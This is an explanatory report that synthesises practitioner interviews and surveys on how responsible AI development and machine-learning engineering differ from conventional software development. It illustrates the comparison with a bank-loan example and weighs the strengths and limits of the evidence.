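# How practitioners distinguish responsible AI development from conventional software development

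## What is being compared, and where does the evidence come from?

Responsible AI is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems fair, safe, private, explainable and accountable, and the principles behind that effort. Conventional software development is the older practice of building programs whose behaviour people specify as explicit rules in code. Since 2019, researchers have interviewed and surveyed practitioners about how building AI systems responsibly differs from building ordinary software. "Practitioners" here means anyone who builds or manages AI systems in industry, including engineers, data scientists, designers, product managers and compliance staff.

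When practitioners compare responsible AI development with conventional software development, they tend to treat two changes as one, although either can happen without the other. The first is that most AI systems learn their behaviour from data, which affects how a team builds and tests them. The second is that a team working responsibly also answers for the system's effects on people, so it may build different things and test for different problems.

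### Written rules and learned models

A bank using conventional software might decide on loan applications with a written rule that approves anyone who earns at least $40,000 a year and refuses everyone else. A manager picks the figure, a programmer codes the rule, and the program applies it identically to every applicant. Anyone who wants to know why the bank refused an application can read the rule, and if the figure is wrong, somebody changes it.

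Now suppose the same bank replaces the rule with a model. It collects records of past loans, which show what it knew when each customer applied (income, existing debts, years in the current job) and whether the customer later repaid. A training program searches the records for patterns that go with repayment and stores them as numerical weights. The model uses those weights to estimate each new applicant's chance of repayment, and the bank approves everyone whose estimate clears a cut-off. People still decide which records to use, what counts as repaid, and where to put the cut-off. But nobody writes down how much income should count against debt. The training program derives that from the records, which cover only customers the bank accepted.

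A machine-learning system is software in which at least one part gets its behaviour from data. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) give the example of a spam filter. People label emails as spam or not spam, the system learns which features go with which label, and it then sorts new mail. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in the textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, add a distinction that matters for the bank. It can train a model on repayment histories, as it does here, or on the past decisions of its own loan officers. In the second case the model learns to imitate the officers, including any prejudice in their judgement.

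Most of the bank's lending system is conventional software either way. The application form, the login page and the customer database all run on written rules, and the same engineer may work on both the form and the model on the same day.

EU law defines "AI" slightly differently. Recital 12, an explanatory clause in the European Union's AI Act, excludes software that runs on "rules defined solely by natural persons", so the income rule does not count as AI. But the European Commission's non-binding guidelines include expert systems, even though these use knowledge encoded by human specialists and need no training data. The guidelines exclude very simple predictors, such as a program that forecasts tomorrow's temperature by averaging last week's, even when these use machine learning. A practitioner who answers a question about "AI" may therefore be thinking of a system that does not learn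 from data.

AI tools that write code do not change the distinction between rules and learned models. If a coding assistant writes the bank's income rule, the result is still a rule that a person asked for and can read. But these tools have changed what people usually mean by "ordinary development". *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) reports an August 2026 survey of 331 Microsoft developers, 89.1% of whom said AI helped them a lot or quite a bit in their daily work. Engineers who spoke to researchers in 2020 were comparing AI work with programming by hand, which is probably no longer the comparison they make.

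### What counts as responsible

Definitions of "responsible" vary more. The voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a common reference point. It describes trustworthy systems as valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair, with harmful bias managed. A June 2023 Google blog post for developers defines responsible AI more narrowly, as the safe deployment of any application that uses AI, and includes privacy, unfair bias and accountability under safety.

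Official wording also changes with politics. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, and NIST is revising it. Two interviewees who both say they practise responsible AI can be describing different duties.

These duties also apply outside machine learning. Engineers who write control software for aircraft or medical devices work to safety standards and have to show what the program does when a component fails. Privacy teams limit what an ordinary database may keep about customers. Accessibility specialists check that a blind applicant can fill in the bank's loan form with a screen reader. NIST acknowledges "myriad standards and best practices" for the risks of traditional software.

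Rule-based software can also do great harm. Barocas and colleagues cite the British Post Office scandal, in which courts convicted hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud over about twenty years because of flawed software. They also describe a smaller case, a program that decided who qualified for a state-provided caregiver. One field asked about foot problems, and an assessor entered "none" for one person because that person was an amputee. They point out that people often blame machine learning for such failures, although none of them originates there.

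### Two differences at once

The bank can use a rule or a model, and in either case its team may or may not attend to social effects, which gives four versions of the same lending system.

| | Team pays no deliberate attention to social effects | Team pays deliberate attention to social effects |
|---|---|---|
| **Written rule** | The bank picks an income figure that looks profitable and programs it. | The bank checks whom the figure shuts out, tells refused applicants the reason and gives them a way to appeal. |
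| **Learned model** | The bank trains a model on past loans and releases whichever version predicts repayment best. | The bank also compares the model's errors between groups of applicants, works out how to explain a refusal and watches the results after release. |

A comparison of "responsible AI" with "conventional software" usually sets the bottom-right cell against the top-left one, which changes both factors at once. Suppose the bank switches from the rule to the model, sets up an ethics review in the same month, and finds that a release now takes ten weeks instead of two. Its engineers will correctly report that responsible AI is slower, but they cannot tell how much of the delay came from the model and how much from the review, which could also have examined the income rule.

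The other two cells help separate the work that comes from learning from data from the work that comes from taking responsibility. Correcting errors in old loan records comes from learning from data, because even a bank that cared only about profit would need to do it. An appeals process comes from taking responsibility, and it would be just as useful to applicants under the income rule. Comparing approval rates between men and women also comes from taking responsibility, and it is useful under the income rule too, since a flat income figure will refuse more people in whichever group earns less.

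Explaining a refusal doesn't fit as neatly into either column. Under the income rule, the explanation takes almost no work, because the only reason for the refusal is that the applicant earned less than $40,000. With a learned model, a team that sees no duty to explain can skip the work. Explaining takes serious work only when a team has a learned model and also accepts the duty, so it makes little sense to attribute all of that work to one cause.

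The extent of the technical difference between AI and traditional software is debatable. The Google post pairs each item on NIST's list of ways in which AI risks differ from those of traditional software with a familiar programming problem. For example, it pairs outdated training data with outdated business requirements, and a pre-trained model from elsewhere with a third-party code library. Some of the pairs are strained (the post likens the unpredictable failures of very large models to those of a program that has to run on different processors), but they are useful for checking claims that AI's problems are new. The most direct study of how responsible AI development differs from conventional development is *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (Rani, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025), which concluded that the ethical issues largely mirror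 those of software engineering at large.

### What the studies can show

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, August 2026) gives the broadest account of the evidence, reviewing 161 studies. Five of its nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have published studies of the kind they review. They started with 45 papers they already knew and ran keyword searches in four computer science databases. They also read the first 300 results for each query in broader databases such as PubMed and Web of Science, then followed citations in both directions until they found nothing new. They included only peer-reviewed papers from 2018 to August 2025 that used interviews, surveys or similar methods with people who work on AI in industry. The earliest two papers date from 2019, and 49 date from 2024.

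The review excluded studies of fairness, privacy, transparency or safety in general software engineering. That limit is sensible for a review of AI practice, but it means the review doesn't cover the top row of the table. The 161 papers include no comparison group of conventional teams, and anything they report about conventional software comes from people who build AI.

Interviews are by far the most common method, used in 106 of the papers with an average of 27 participants. Most interviews in this field are semi-structured: the researcher prepares questions but follows up freely. This is a good way to learn why a team skipped a test, who overruled whom, or what people do when the official process does not fit. One credible account of a product released over an engineer's objection is enough to establish that this happens, but even thirty would not establish how often.

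All of this evidence is self-reported, and people have reasons to shade what they say on this subject. Few will tell a stranger that they don't care whether their product discriminates, and those who volunteer for an interview about AI ethics probably care more about it than colleagues who don't. Bias can also make practice look worse than it is, since a fairness specialist has some interest in describing fairness work as short of staff and money. Outsiders can rarely check these accounts. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (November 2026), an interview study, describes employers, job titles, technologies and locations only in general terms because the field is so small that readers might recognise the participants. As a result, readers can't compare what participants said with what their employers did.

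Surveys, which 28 of the papers use, reach more people (201 on average, and around 1,000 in several), so they look better suited to questions of "how many", though much depends on who answers. Rani and colleagues, for instance, used a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to reach. They gathered 51 responses through their industry contacts and through posts on Reddit, Stack Overflow, LinkedIn and in professional groups. Non-random sampling is common in the discipline. In *Sampling in Software Engineering Research*, Baltes and Ralph (2020) drew 120 papers at random from four leading software engineering outlets and examined 204 steps in which researchers selected what to study. The researchers chose by their own criteria in 73% of those steps, took what was convenient in 11.3%, and selected at random in only about 8%.

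Random selection alone would not make the results apply to practitioners in general. Baltes and Ralph stress that a larger sample cannot correct for a biased list of candidates. The Microsoft survey invited 4,000 randomly chosen developers, but its results still describe only the people at one company who chose to reply. According to Baltes and Ralph, a broad non-random sample can support a claim that two things are associated, but an exact percentage from it is unreliable.

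Deng and colleagues found four surveys that asked practitioners to rank the principles of responsible AI. All four put privacy first, but two ranked fairness and transparency high while the other two ranked them below reliability and safety. Deng and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in setting and sampling. That explanation is plausible, and it also means that none of the four rankings should be taken to represent practitioners in general.

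Workshops appear in 26 papers, 18 of which also include interviews. Typically, about a dozen people work on an exercise, often with a checklist or prototype that the researchers provide. Workshops are good for finding out where a tool confuses people, but much less useful for learning whether the same people would use it in the week before a launch. Only three papers used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe and question people at work, and only two ran controlled experiments. So when practitioners say that a new review process made their product fairer, researchers can almost never compare their team with a similar one that didn't use the process.

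Claims about change over time also need care, because the review mostly compares earlier papers with later ones that studied different people at different companies. One exception is a study by Emmanuelle Vaast, who returned in 2023 to the same 26 practitioners first interviewed in 2020. More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies give responsible AI work low priority. This is strong evidence that the complaint is widespread, but it doesn't show what share of companies give the work low priority.

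Most samples in the corpus are Western, and only nine papers include participants from Asia. Machine-learning engineers, responsible AI specialists and user-experience researchers appear often, while lawyers, executives and procurement staff appear much less. The largest gap is in the technology studied, because most of the studies deal with predictive systems similar to the bank's loan model and few deal with generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Deng and colleagues call for research inside frontier laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable general models. They say it is unclear whether findings about documentation, accountability and expertise apply to that work.

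## How does building software that learns from data differ from writing code?

If the bank replaced its income rule with a learned model, its engineers would have to work differently even if nobody there considered fairness. They would need usable records of past loans, a way to tell a good model from a bad one, and a plan for when applicants no longer resemble the people in those records. Researchers described these changes in several studies between 2019 and 2023. Most of the teams studied trained their own models, which many product teams no longer do, so the findings partly describe past practice. They are still the best evidence of how learning from data changes software work.

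### How Microsoft teams worked in 2019

*Software Engineering for Machine Learning* (Amershi, Begel and colleagues, 2019) draws on interviews with 14 people at Microsoft, largely in senior roles, and a later questionnaire sent to 4,195 members of the company's internal mailing lists on AI and machine learning. The questionnaire received 551 replies, or 13.1% (the paper prints 13.6%). Eight of the nine authors worked at Microsoft Research. The paper mentions the company's principles on fairness and accountability but treats them as outside its scope. This makes it useful for this section, because the differences it reports come almost entirely from the technology.

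They describe the work as nine stages. For the bank's loan model, these would look roughly like this:

1. **Model requirements.** The team decides whether a model suits the problem, and what kind.
2. **Data collection.** It gathers records of past loans.
3. **Data cleaning.** It removes wrong or noisy records, such as a customer with a negative income.
4. **Data labelling.** It attaches the right answer to each record, in this case whether the customer repaid.
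5. **Feature engineering.** It chooses and calculates the inputs, such as debt as a share of income.
6. **Model training.** The training program sets the model's weights.
7. **Model evaluation.** The team measures the model's accuracy on records it kept out of training.
8. **Deployment.** It puts the model into the lending system.
9. **Monitoring.** It watches for errors once real applicants arrive.

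The order is only approximate. Poor results in evaluation or monitoring can send a team back to any earlier stage, and trouble in training can send it back to choosing inputs. For example, if the bank starts lending to students, monitoring may show that the model performs poorly for them, and the team then has to collect records about students and repeat the later stages.

Conventional teams also work in loops. Many teams at Microsoft already used Agile methods, releasing small changes often and adjusting to feedback. According to Amershi and colleagues, machine learning is unusual in how much experimenting it takes to get a good model. A team that trains a loan model may find after two months that the bank's records can't support the accuracy its managers want, whereas a programmer who codes the income rule knows before starting that it can be done.

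### Data, skills and entanglement

Amershi and colleagues identified three differences that they considered fundamental. The first is finding, managing and tracking data. Programmers have mature tools that record who changed which line of code and when, but in 2019 nothing comparable existed for data. A single dataset can also mix records that follow different definitions. For example, "income" in the bank's records might mean salary before 2015 and salary plus bonuses afterwards. A team of forty can't rely on memory to keep track of this, as one engineer working alone could. Some Microsoft teams therefore tagged every model with the data it was trained on, and every dataset with its origin and the version of the code that extracted it.

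The second difference is the skill needed to adapt existing software. A programmer who wants a code library to behave slightly differently can copy the source and edit it with ordinary programming skills. If the bank wants to use its mortgage model for car loans, there is no line of code to edit for that change, so it may have to collect new records and retrain the model, or replace it. Amershi and colleagues point out that this can take as much work and expertise as building the original, and that many software developers never learned how to do it.

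The third difference is entanglement. In conventional software, programmers divide a system into modules so that one team can change its part without disturbing the others. Learned models are harder to separate, because a change to one can affect how well another works even when the two share no code.

Suppose the bank has a second model that reads scanned payslips, and its readings are 10% too low. An applicant who earns $40,000 appears in the records as earning $36,000. The loan model learns from those records that people with a reading of $36,000 usually repay. Then the payslip team fixes its model. Someone who earns $36,000 now gets a reading of $36,000, and the loan model scores that person like the $40,000 earners in its training records. The bank begins to approve loans it would have refused before the fix, and more of them go unpaid. Fixing the payslip model has made the system as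 a whole worse because nobody retrained the loan model on the corrected readings.

Retraining the loan model on correct readings would solve the problem, provided the payslip team knows that the loan model depends on its work. Conventional programs can also come to depend on each other's bugs. But if a programmer had compensated for the low readings by hand, others could find the correction in the code. In the loan model, the correction is spread across weights learned in training.

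### Which difficulties fade with experience?

Some of these problems might come only from inexperience. To check, Amershi and colleagues sorted 308 respondents into three groups by years of AI experience and ranked the difficulties each group mentioned most often. Several ranks are tied.

| Difficulty | Least experienced | Middle group | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding, cleaning and managing data | 1 | 1 | 1 |
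| Support for the whole pipeline, from data to released model | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Collaboration and working culture | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Education and training | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Integrating AI into larger systems | 5 | 16 | 13 |
| AI tools | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Scale | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Changing, evaluating and deploying models | 15 | 6 | 4 |

Education and integration matter much less to experienced people, while tools, scale and evaluation matter more. Every group ranks data first, so inexperience is a poor explanation for its top ranking.

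The paper's introduction presents this as a change that happens while teams mature, but the ranking doesn't support that. It compares three groups of different people who answered at the same time, grouped by their personal experience. Team experience appears only in a separate statistical analysis, where the one significant association was that people on more experienced teams mentioned problems with tools more often. Amershi and colleagues suspect that experienced engineers get the harder jobs. If so, evaluation may rank higher among them because they are the ones who do it.

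### How large are the differences?

The Microsoft respondents all came from mailing lists about AI, so the study has no conventional developers to compare them with. *How does Machine Learning Change Software Development Practices?* (Wan, Xia and colleagues, 2019) did include such a group. The researchers first interviewed 14 practitioners at three companies in Hangzhou, China, all of whom had built both kinds of software. They averaged 5.2 years on conventional systems and 2.4 years on machine learning. The researchers used the interviews to draw up 80 statements about how the two differ.

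They then took the list to three focus groups, with nine professionals in total who had also done both kinds of work. Based on the groups' responses, they dropped 49 of the 80 statements. They dropped 42 because more than half of the participants saw no obvious difference between machine learning and other development, and the other seven because participants didn't understand the difference or didn't think there was one.

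The remaining 31 statements went into a survey of 342 practitioners, 98 of whom worked on machine-learning products and 244 on other software. About three-quarters lived in China. Each person rated statements such as "My coding workload is heavy" for their own product, and the researchers compared the two groups' answers. This is a better design than asking people to compare the two kinds of development, since it relies less on their theories about the difference. However, the survey opened by explaining its purpose, which Wan and colleagues acknowledge may have led people to exaggerate.

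Thirteen of the 31 statements showed a statistically significant difference between the two groups. Wan and colleagues measured the size of each difference with Cliff's delta, which pairs every person in one group with every person in the other. It is the share of pairs in which the machine-learning person agrees more strongly, minus the share in which the other person does. It is zero when neither group tends to agree more, and 1 or −1 when the groups' answers don't overlap. The researchers classed values from 0.147 up to 0.33 as small, and from 0.33 up to 0.474 as medium.

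| Statement about the respondent's own software (shortened) | Cliff's delta |
|---|---|
| It requires knowledge of mathematics, information theory and statistics | 0.45 |
| Detailed design takes a long time and many iterations | 0.32 |
| It is easy to plan the development tasks accurately | −0.32 |
| Requirements should allow for a predictable decline in performance | 0.29 |
| Development requires frequent communication with clients | −0.29 |
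| Collecting test data is labour-intensive | 0.27 |
| Data processing is important to success | 0.26 |
| The team uses automated testing tools | 0.26 |
| There is a clear roadmap for building it | −0.24 |
| Good test results guarantee good performance in production | −0.23 |
| The available data limit what it can do | 0.22 |
| Settling the requirements takes many preliminary experiments | 0.20 |
| The high-level architecture is relatively fixed | −0.20 |

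Only the difference in the need for mathematics and statistics is medium-sized. The others are small. Interviewees had said that machine-learning teams use automated testing tools less and have a more fixed architecture, but the survey answers showed small differences in the opposite direction on both.

The mix of machine-learning respondents probably explains the testing result. Of the 98, 39 built frameworks and libraries, which are largely code that people write, and 59 built applications. The framework builders were much more likely to use automated testing tools (a delta of 0.48), and the application builders were more likely, by the same margin, to say that data limited their product. Both gaps are wider than any in the survey between machine learning and conventional software, so what a person builds can matter more than whether it involves machine learning.

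Several claims that practitioners often make were not supported. Interviewees said that machine-learning bugs tend to be in the data, but the two groups were almost equally likely to say that bugs are usually in the code (−0.01). They barely differed on whether test results are hard to reproduce (0.04) and did not differ significantly on whether requirements are uncertain (0.10).

People with experience of both kinds of work proposed 80 differences, but only 11 survived the focus groups and then showed up in the survey in the expected direction. This suggests that practitioners readily blame machine learning for problems that other developers also have. It doesn't prove that the other 69 statements are false. The nine people who helped remove 49 of them could have been wrong, and those 49 were never surveyed. The count also gives equal weight to trivial and important statements.

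### Old problems and new ones

Later work supports this. In *A Meta-Summary of Challenges in Building Products with ML Components*, Nahar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) pooled 50 interview and survey studies with more than 4,758 participants and grouped 520 passages about difficulties. Difficulty testing and debugging models appeared in 19 of the 50 papers, often because nobody could say how many mistakes, or which kinds, were acceptable. Seventeen papers mentioned poor data quality, and another 17 mentioned customers or colleagues who expected too much of AI. Eleven mentioned entanglement and related design problems.

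These counts show how many papers mention a problem, not how many teams have it. The Microsoft study is one of the 50, so the pooled results partly repeat it. Nahar and colleagues also say that their data can't support a direct comparison with conventional software. They judge the problems with data and models to be new, along with some in architecture and testing. Unclear requirements, processes that don't fit the work and poor collaboration are old problems that machine learning seems to make worse. *AI Education in a Mirror* (2025), a study of academic and industry experts, adds scalability and limited resources to the list of familiar problems.

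Machine-learning teams didn't always use the remedies that engineers already have for some of the old problems. In *Adoption and Effects of Software Engineering Best Practices in Machine Learning*, Serban, van der Blom and colleagues (2020) asked 313 practitioners whether their teams followed 29 recommended practices. Six were traditional, eight were traditional practices modified for machine learning, and 15 were new. The researchers concluded that teams tend to adopt traditional practices less than those specific to machine learning.

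Teams had adopted traditional practices almost as widely as new ones. On average, 47.8% of respondents said their team had mostly or completely adopted a traditional practice, compared with 50.0% for a new one and 42.0% for a modified one. Adoption varied among the traditional practices. The three that concern teamwork, such as a shared list of tasks, ranked 8th to 10th out of 29. Checking code quality with automatic analysis ranked 24th, and automated regression tests, which check that a change hasn't broken something that used to work, ranked 27th.

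A lending system with a model in it still contains plenty of ordinary code, so learning from data doesn't explain why a team would skip regression tests. The team's background may explain it better. Serban and colleagues added the six traditional practices because they thought people with a strong machine-learning background might not know them. But their sample included no conventional teams, and they note that testing and documentation cause trouble in traditional software too, so a survey of ordinary developers might have found the same neglect.

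### What changed with pretrained models

Product teams now often start with a pretrained model, which another company has trained on an enormous amount of data. They adapt it mainly by writing plain-language instructions, called a prompt. This approach has changed all three differences that Amershi and colleagues described.

In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) studied people who build coding agents, programs that use a language model to carry out software tasks with little supervision. They interviewed 20 practitioners from 12 organisations between February and May 2026, then surveyed 80 more. They describe seven stages of building an agent: requirements, evaluation, data, construction, testing and deployment, human feedback, and maintenance. Evaluation now comes near the start, and the data stage has become conditional because teams that rely on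 prompts often don't need training data. These teams still need data to judge the results, and one participant called curated data and curated evaluation the most challenging part of the work.

Adapting a model has become much easier. In 2019 Amershi and colleagues observed that an engineer can't change a model's parameters with a text editor. That is still true, but engineers can now change a model's behaviour by editing a text prompt. The teams that Lyu and colleagues interviewed generally tried prompts first and trained a model further only when prompts weren't enough. Few considered training their own model from scratch. A single language model can now both understand English and take pizza orders, whereas Amershi and colleagues wrote that a team couldn't yet combine separate models for these tasks and expect them to work together.

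People who come from conventional software still find it hard to think statistically. *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Nahar, Kästner and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 26 people at Microsoft who were adding language models to products, and on 332 survey replies, 182 of them about language models. One interviewee described engineers who treated a benchmark (a set of cases for measuring a model) like a unit test (a small check that code must always pass). They wanted every case to succeed, when 63 failures might simply show the system's limits. About a third of respondents had brought in data scientists to help write tests.

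Judging whether an output is correct has become harder than with older models. The bank's records show who repaid, so its team can count the loan model's mistakes. If the bank asks a language model to summarise an applicant's file, many summaries could be acceptable, and no record shows which is right. One of the people Nahar and colleagues interviewed said the hardest question was "What is a bug?" In the survey, 76.6% of respondents reported laborious manual testing.

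Entanglement now extends across companies. Machine-learning engineers have a saying that changing anything changes everything, to which Lyu and colleagues add "change nothing, change everything". A product can behave differently when its team has changed neither the code nor the prompts, because the supplier has updated the model. Even an improved model can cause trouble, and participants described rules and fallbacks, built around a weak model, that held back its stronger successor. In the Microsoft survey, 40.4% reported problems with moving from one model to another.

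This newer evidence shows how the work has changed more clearly than how much it has changed. Fifteen of the 20 people Lyu and colleagues interviewed worked at large technology companies, and people who build coding agents are unusual because they use their own kind of product all day. In the follow-up survey, between 71% and 95% of respondents agreed with each process change the researchers had identified. But they rated statements the researchers had written, and the survey had no comparison group of conventional developers. Wan and colleagues' 80 statements show how many plausible differences can disappear under a stricter test.

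### AI-written code changes the comparison

Conventional development has also moved away from programming by hand. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), which drew 30,903 responses, 80% of respondents used AI for at least an hour a day. Lyu and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that its coding agent had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026. One of their interviewees had not personally written a line of code in six months but had probably submitted more than 100,000 lines.

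Developers who use AI coding assistants spend more of their time directing and checking the AI's work. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), which followed engineers over time, describes them moving from doing the work to supervising it, although some let AI handle only low-risk tasks. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) cites a longitudinal study, probably the same one, in which 82% of developers said they spent less time writing code.

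Conventional software development has started to look like machine learning, where teams have always checked results they didn't produce themselves. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) takes this idea furthest. It argues that engineers are moving from building each behaviour themselves to setting up conditions in which good behaviour is likely, which could almost describe training a model. But the argument is conceptual, and the evidence from practitioners is more mixed.

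The sources disagree about code review. Lyu and colleagues found that reviewing AI-written code had become more central to the job. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) reports that code review, debugging, design and searching documentation all matter less when people program with AI. It also found relatively small average differences in the core work of producing code, and larger differences overall among experienced engineers.

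Both findings could be true if review has become more necessary and people do less of it. Participants in a roundtable described in *Skills for the future software profession* (2026) observed that developers increasingly accept AI-written code with little scrutiny. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees said that a week's changes used to run to a few hundred lines but could now reach 10,000 or 20,000, and that people had started to give up reading them. Lyu and colleagues use the term "comprehension debt" for what results when a team accepts working code before anyone can explain it or safely change it. In the Stack Overflow survey, the most common answer about trust, at 48%, was that respondents trusted AI output when they could easily verify it, which they can't do with code they don't have time to read.

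Some practitioners think this worry will pass. One told Lyu and colleagues that programmers at first distrusted compilers, which translate code into machine instructions, and wanted to check the machine code, but that most people eventually stopped writing machine code. This person expected the same to happen with AI. The comparison is limited because a compiler follows fixed rules, whereas a coding agent can write two different programs in response to the same request.

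Even so, AI-written code differs from a learned model in how it can be tested and corrected. If an agent writes the bank's income rule, a tester can enter $39,999 and $40,000 to check the cut-off. If the result is wrong, a person or another agent can find the faulty line and correct it. The loan model has no single line to correct, and no pair of test cases can settle whether it is right about applicants in general. The teams in Lyu and colleagues' study made the same distinction in their own products, testing the parts that should behave identically every time and separately evaluating the parts that vary.

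Faster coding has also drawn attention to work that is common to both kinds of development. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees said, "Writing code isn't the slow bit, it never was," then listed gathering requirements, dealing with other teams, deployment and running tests. Practitioners in the earlier studies had blamed much the same problems on machine learning.

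## What do practitioners say responsible development adds?

Taking responsibility for a system's effects on people may add work beyond the work of building a system that learns from data. As their first research question, Rani and colleagues asked which factors distinguish decision-making in responsible AI development from that in conventional software development. They interviewed seven practitioners, checked the interview findings with a survey that drew 51 replies, and then presented the results to four people who work in AI.

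### Who answered

The seven interviewees came from the researchers' industry contacts, and each had at least five years' experience. They included a head of AI development, a product manager, a machine-learning engineer and two full-stack engineers, who write both the screens a user sees and the programs behind them. Four gave their main expertise as software, and three as software and AI. The researchers stopped at seven because they were no longer hearing anything new. That seems early for people in such different jobs, and a tester or a lawyer might have raised something the seven did not.

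The survey provides less evidence about how AI and conventional development differ than its size suggests. About half of the respondents (51%) worked in software development and another 27.5% in both software and AI. Only 5.9%, or three people, described themselves as AI software developers. None of the 16 rating questions in the paper required a comparison between AI work and conventional work, and several treated "AI/software" as a single category, so people who had never worked on AI could have answered those. The evidence for the reported differences therefore comes mainly from the seven interviews.

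The four experts heard the findings before discussing them, and Rani and colleagues acknowledge that leading questions could have shaped the answers. The experts' agreement is therefore weak confirmation, although they challenged some of the recommendations.

### Five reported differences

Participants described AI results as harder to predict. One full-stack engineer said that AI results, unlike those of conventional software, are sometimes not quite what you expect. A data engineering consultant said the key difference was decisions about data. Because an AI system's behaviour depends on its data, Rani and colleagues conclude that teams have to settle the source, quality and amount of data while they are still working on requirements and design.

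They also conclude that ethical choices have to come earlier, for much the same reason. The product manager wanted to build in as much control as possible and to tell users about whatever the team could not control. Participants also said AI systems need constant monitoring after release. The head of AI development added that the team worked in a more modular way because the field changes so fast, but that has more to do with the state of the market than with responsibility.

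The bank from the earlier examples can show how far each difference depends on using a learned model.

| Reported difference | With the learned loan model | With the $40,000 income rule |
|---|---|---|
| Results are harder to predict | The team can't tell from the design how the model will treat an unusual applicant. | Anyone can work out the decision from the rule. |
| Data needs more decisions | The team chooses which past loans the model learns from. | The bank still decides what to store about applicants and for how long. |
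| Ethical choices come earlier | If the records leave out a group of customers, the team may have to collect more and retrain. | Choosing $40,000 is an ethical choice too, but somebody can change the figure in a minute. |
| Teams must be open about what they can't control | The bank warns staff and applicants that the model can be wrong in ways nobody has foreseen. | The bank can publish the rule, and applicants can check it themselves. |
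| Monitoring continues after release | The team checks whether new applicants still resemble the people in the records. | The bank checks whether inflation has made the figure unreasonable. |

The unpredictable results and the decisions about data come mostly from the technology. The other three depend at least partly on what the team feels it owes people. For example, a profit-minded bank would check whether its model approves loans that go unpaid, but it would have less reason to look for applicants the model wrongly refuses, because refusing them causes few losses that it can see.

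### A difference of kind or of degree?

Rani and colleagues write that decision-making in responsible AI development "significantly diverges" from conventional practice. They say this is because it prioritizes ethics and social effects, while conventional development often focuses on performance and functionality. This compares a careful AI team with a careless conventional one, so it can't show how much of the difference comes from AI.

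They then weaken the claim by conceding that the ethical issues and the problems of handling data exist in both kinds of development. In their view, AI has exposed issues that conventional teams often failed to notice or deal with. If they are right, much of what AI has added is attention to problems that already existed.

AI work may also seem more complex because people have had less practice at it, in which case the difference should shrink as they gain experience. Inexperience probably explains only some of the difference, since even the most experienced people in the 2019 Microsoft study ranked data as their main difficulty.

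Rani and colleagues also suspect that public debate influenced how participants talked, because their stories about AI were so often about ethics, transparency and effects on society. People who read much more about bias in algorithms than in conventional software are likely to think of ethics as an AI subject.

Most of the evidence therefore points to a difference of degree, as does the paper's wording, in which ethics is "more essential" in AI work and questions of privacy and consent are "more pronounced". The best candidate for a difference of kind is openness about what a team can't control. Conventional programs also have unknown faults, and the income rule also excludes people who would have repaid, but the bank can state exactly which applicants the rule excludes. It can't do that for the model in any form that an applicant could check, so it has to be open in other ways, such as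 publishing error rates or offering human review. This openness, like the work of explaining a refusal, comes from the combination of the learned model and the sense of duty.

### Working with other disciplines

In the survey, 66.6% of respondents rated collaboration across disciplines as important or extremely critical for responsible AI, and nobody rated it as not critical. Yet about 30% said they never worked with experts from non-technical fields such as ethics or law on AI projects, and only about 4% said they always did. Some of this apparent gap between belief and practice may come from the sample, because many respondents worked in ordinary software development, and anyone with no AI projects would also have had to answer "never".

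Rani and colleagues recommend what they call H-shaped competency, meaning one person has deep expertise in both a technical field and ethics. The experts liked the idea but didn't think employers should require it. A data scientist at a large technology company pointed out that not every technical person would want the training. Another, in finance, thought that one person would struggle to do both jobs well. The chief technology officer of a seven-person healthcare company suggested that people need only understand the basic principles and know whom to consult when they face a dilemma.

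That standard seems more realistic, given what respondents said about their training. More of them gave their employer's ethics training the lowest rating than the highest. The machine-learning engineer said talking about ethics at work came purely from personal views. In the survey, too, most people said their own values strongly influenced how they developed software, which suggests that responsible practice often depends on who is on the team.

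The experts agreed that monitoring helps, but one said it depends on whether a company can pay for it, and another said it depends on the type of project.

### Which principles get attention?

Privacy is usually the principle practitioners know best. For *Ethics Practices in AI Development*, Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer (2025) surveyed 414 people in 43 countries in August and September 2024, 307 of whom had professional experience developing AI. They recruited two-thirds through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and the rest through online forums and social media.

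Among respondents with AI experience, 92.3% were at least somewhat familiar with data protection and privacy, 89.3% with transparency and explainability, and 88.0% with accountability. Democracy and the rule of law came last, at 75.7%. Privacy was also the principle they most often considered in their development work, followed by transparency.

The 107 people without AI experience serve as a rough comparison group. The Prolific recruits all worked in software-related industries and knew at least one common programming language, but they also used AI tools every week. Among people without AI experience, 81.2% were familiar with privacy, but fewer than 70% were familiar with transparency or accountability. Familiarity among people with AI experience was about 11 percentage points higher for privacy and at least 18 points higher for the other two. The privacy gap may be smaller partly because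 familiarity was already high in the comparison group. Still, the pattern suggests that AI developers share their concern for privacy with the rest of the software industry, while transparency and accountability are more specific to AI work.

According to Deng and colleagues, privacy was the main concern practitioners raised in the studies from 2019 to 2022, because of laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). But they usually raised it about software in general rather than about AI.

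Practitioners may know about ethical principles without using them, and those who say they consider ethics may consider only part of it. In Baldwin and colleagues' survey, 68% of people with AI experience said they always or often considered ethical principles in their work. Quality assurance staff, who test products before release, were among the most likely to say they did so at least occasionally (92.3%, against 85.4% of developers). Yet they gave less attention to every principle except privacy than people in most other roles did.

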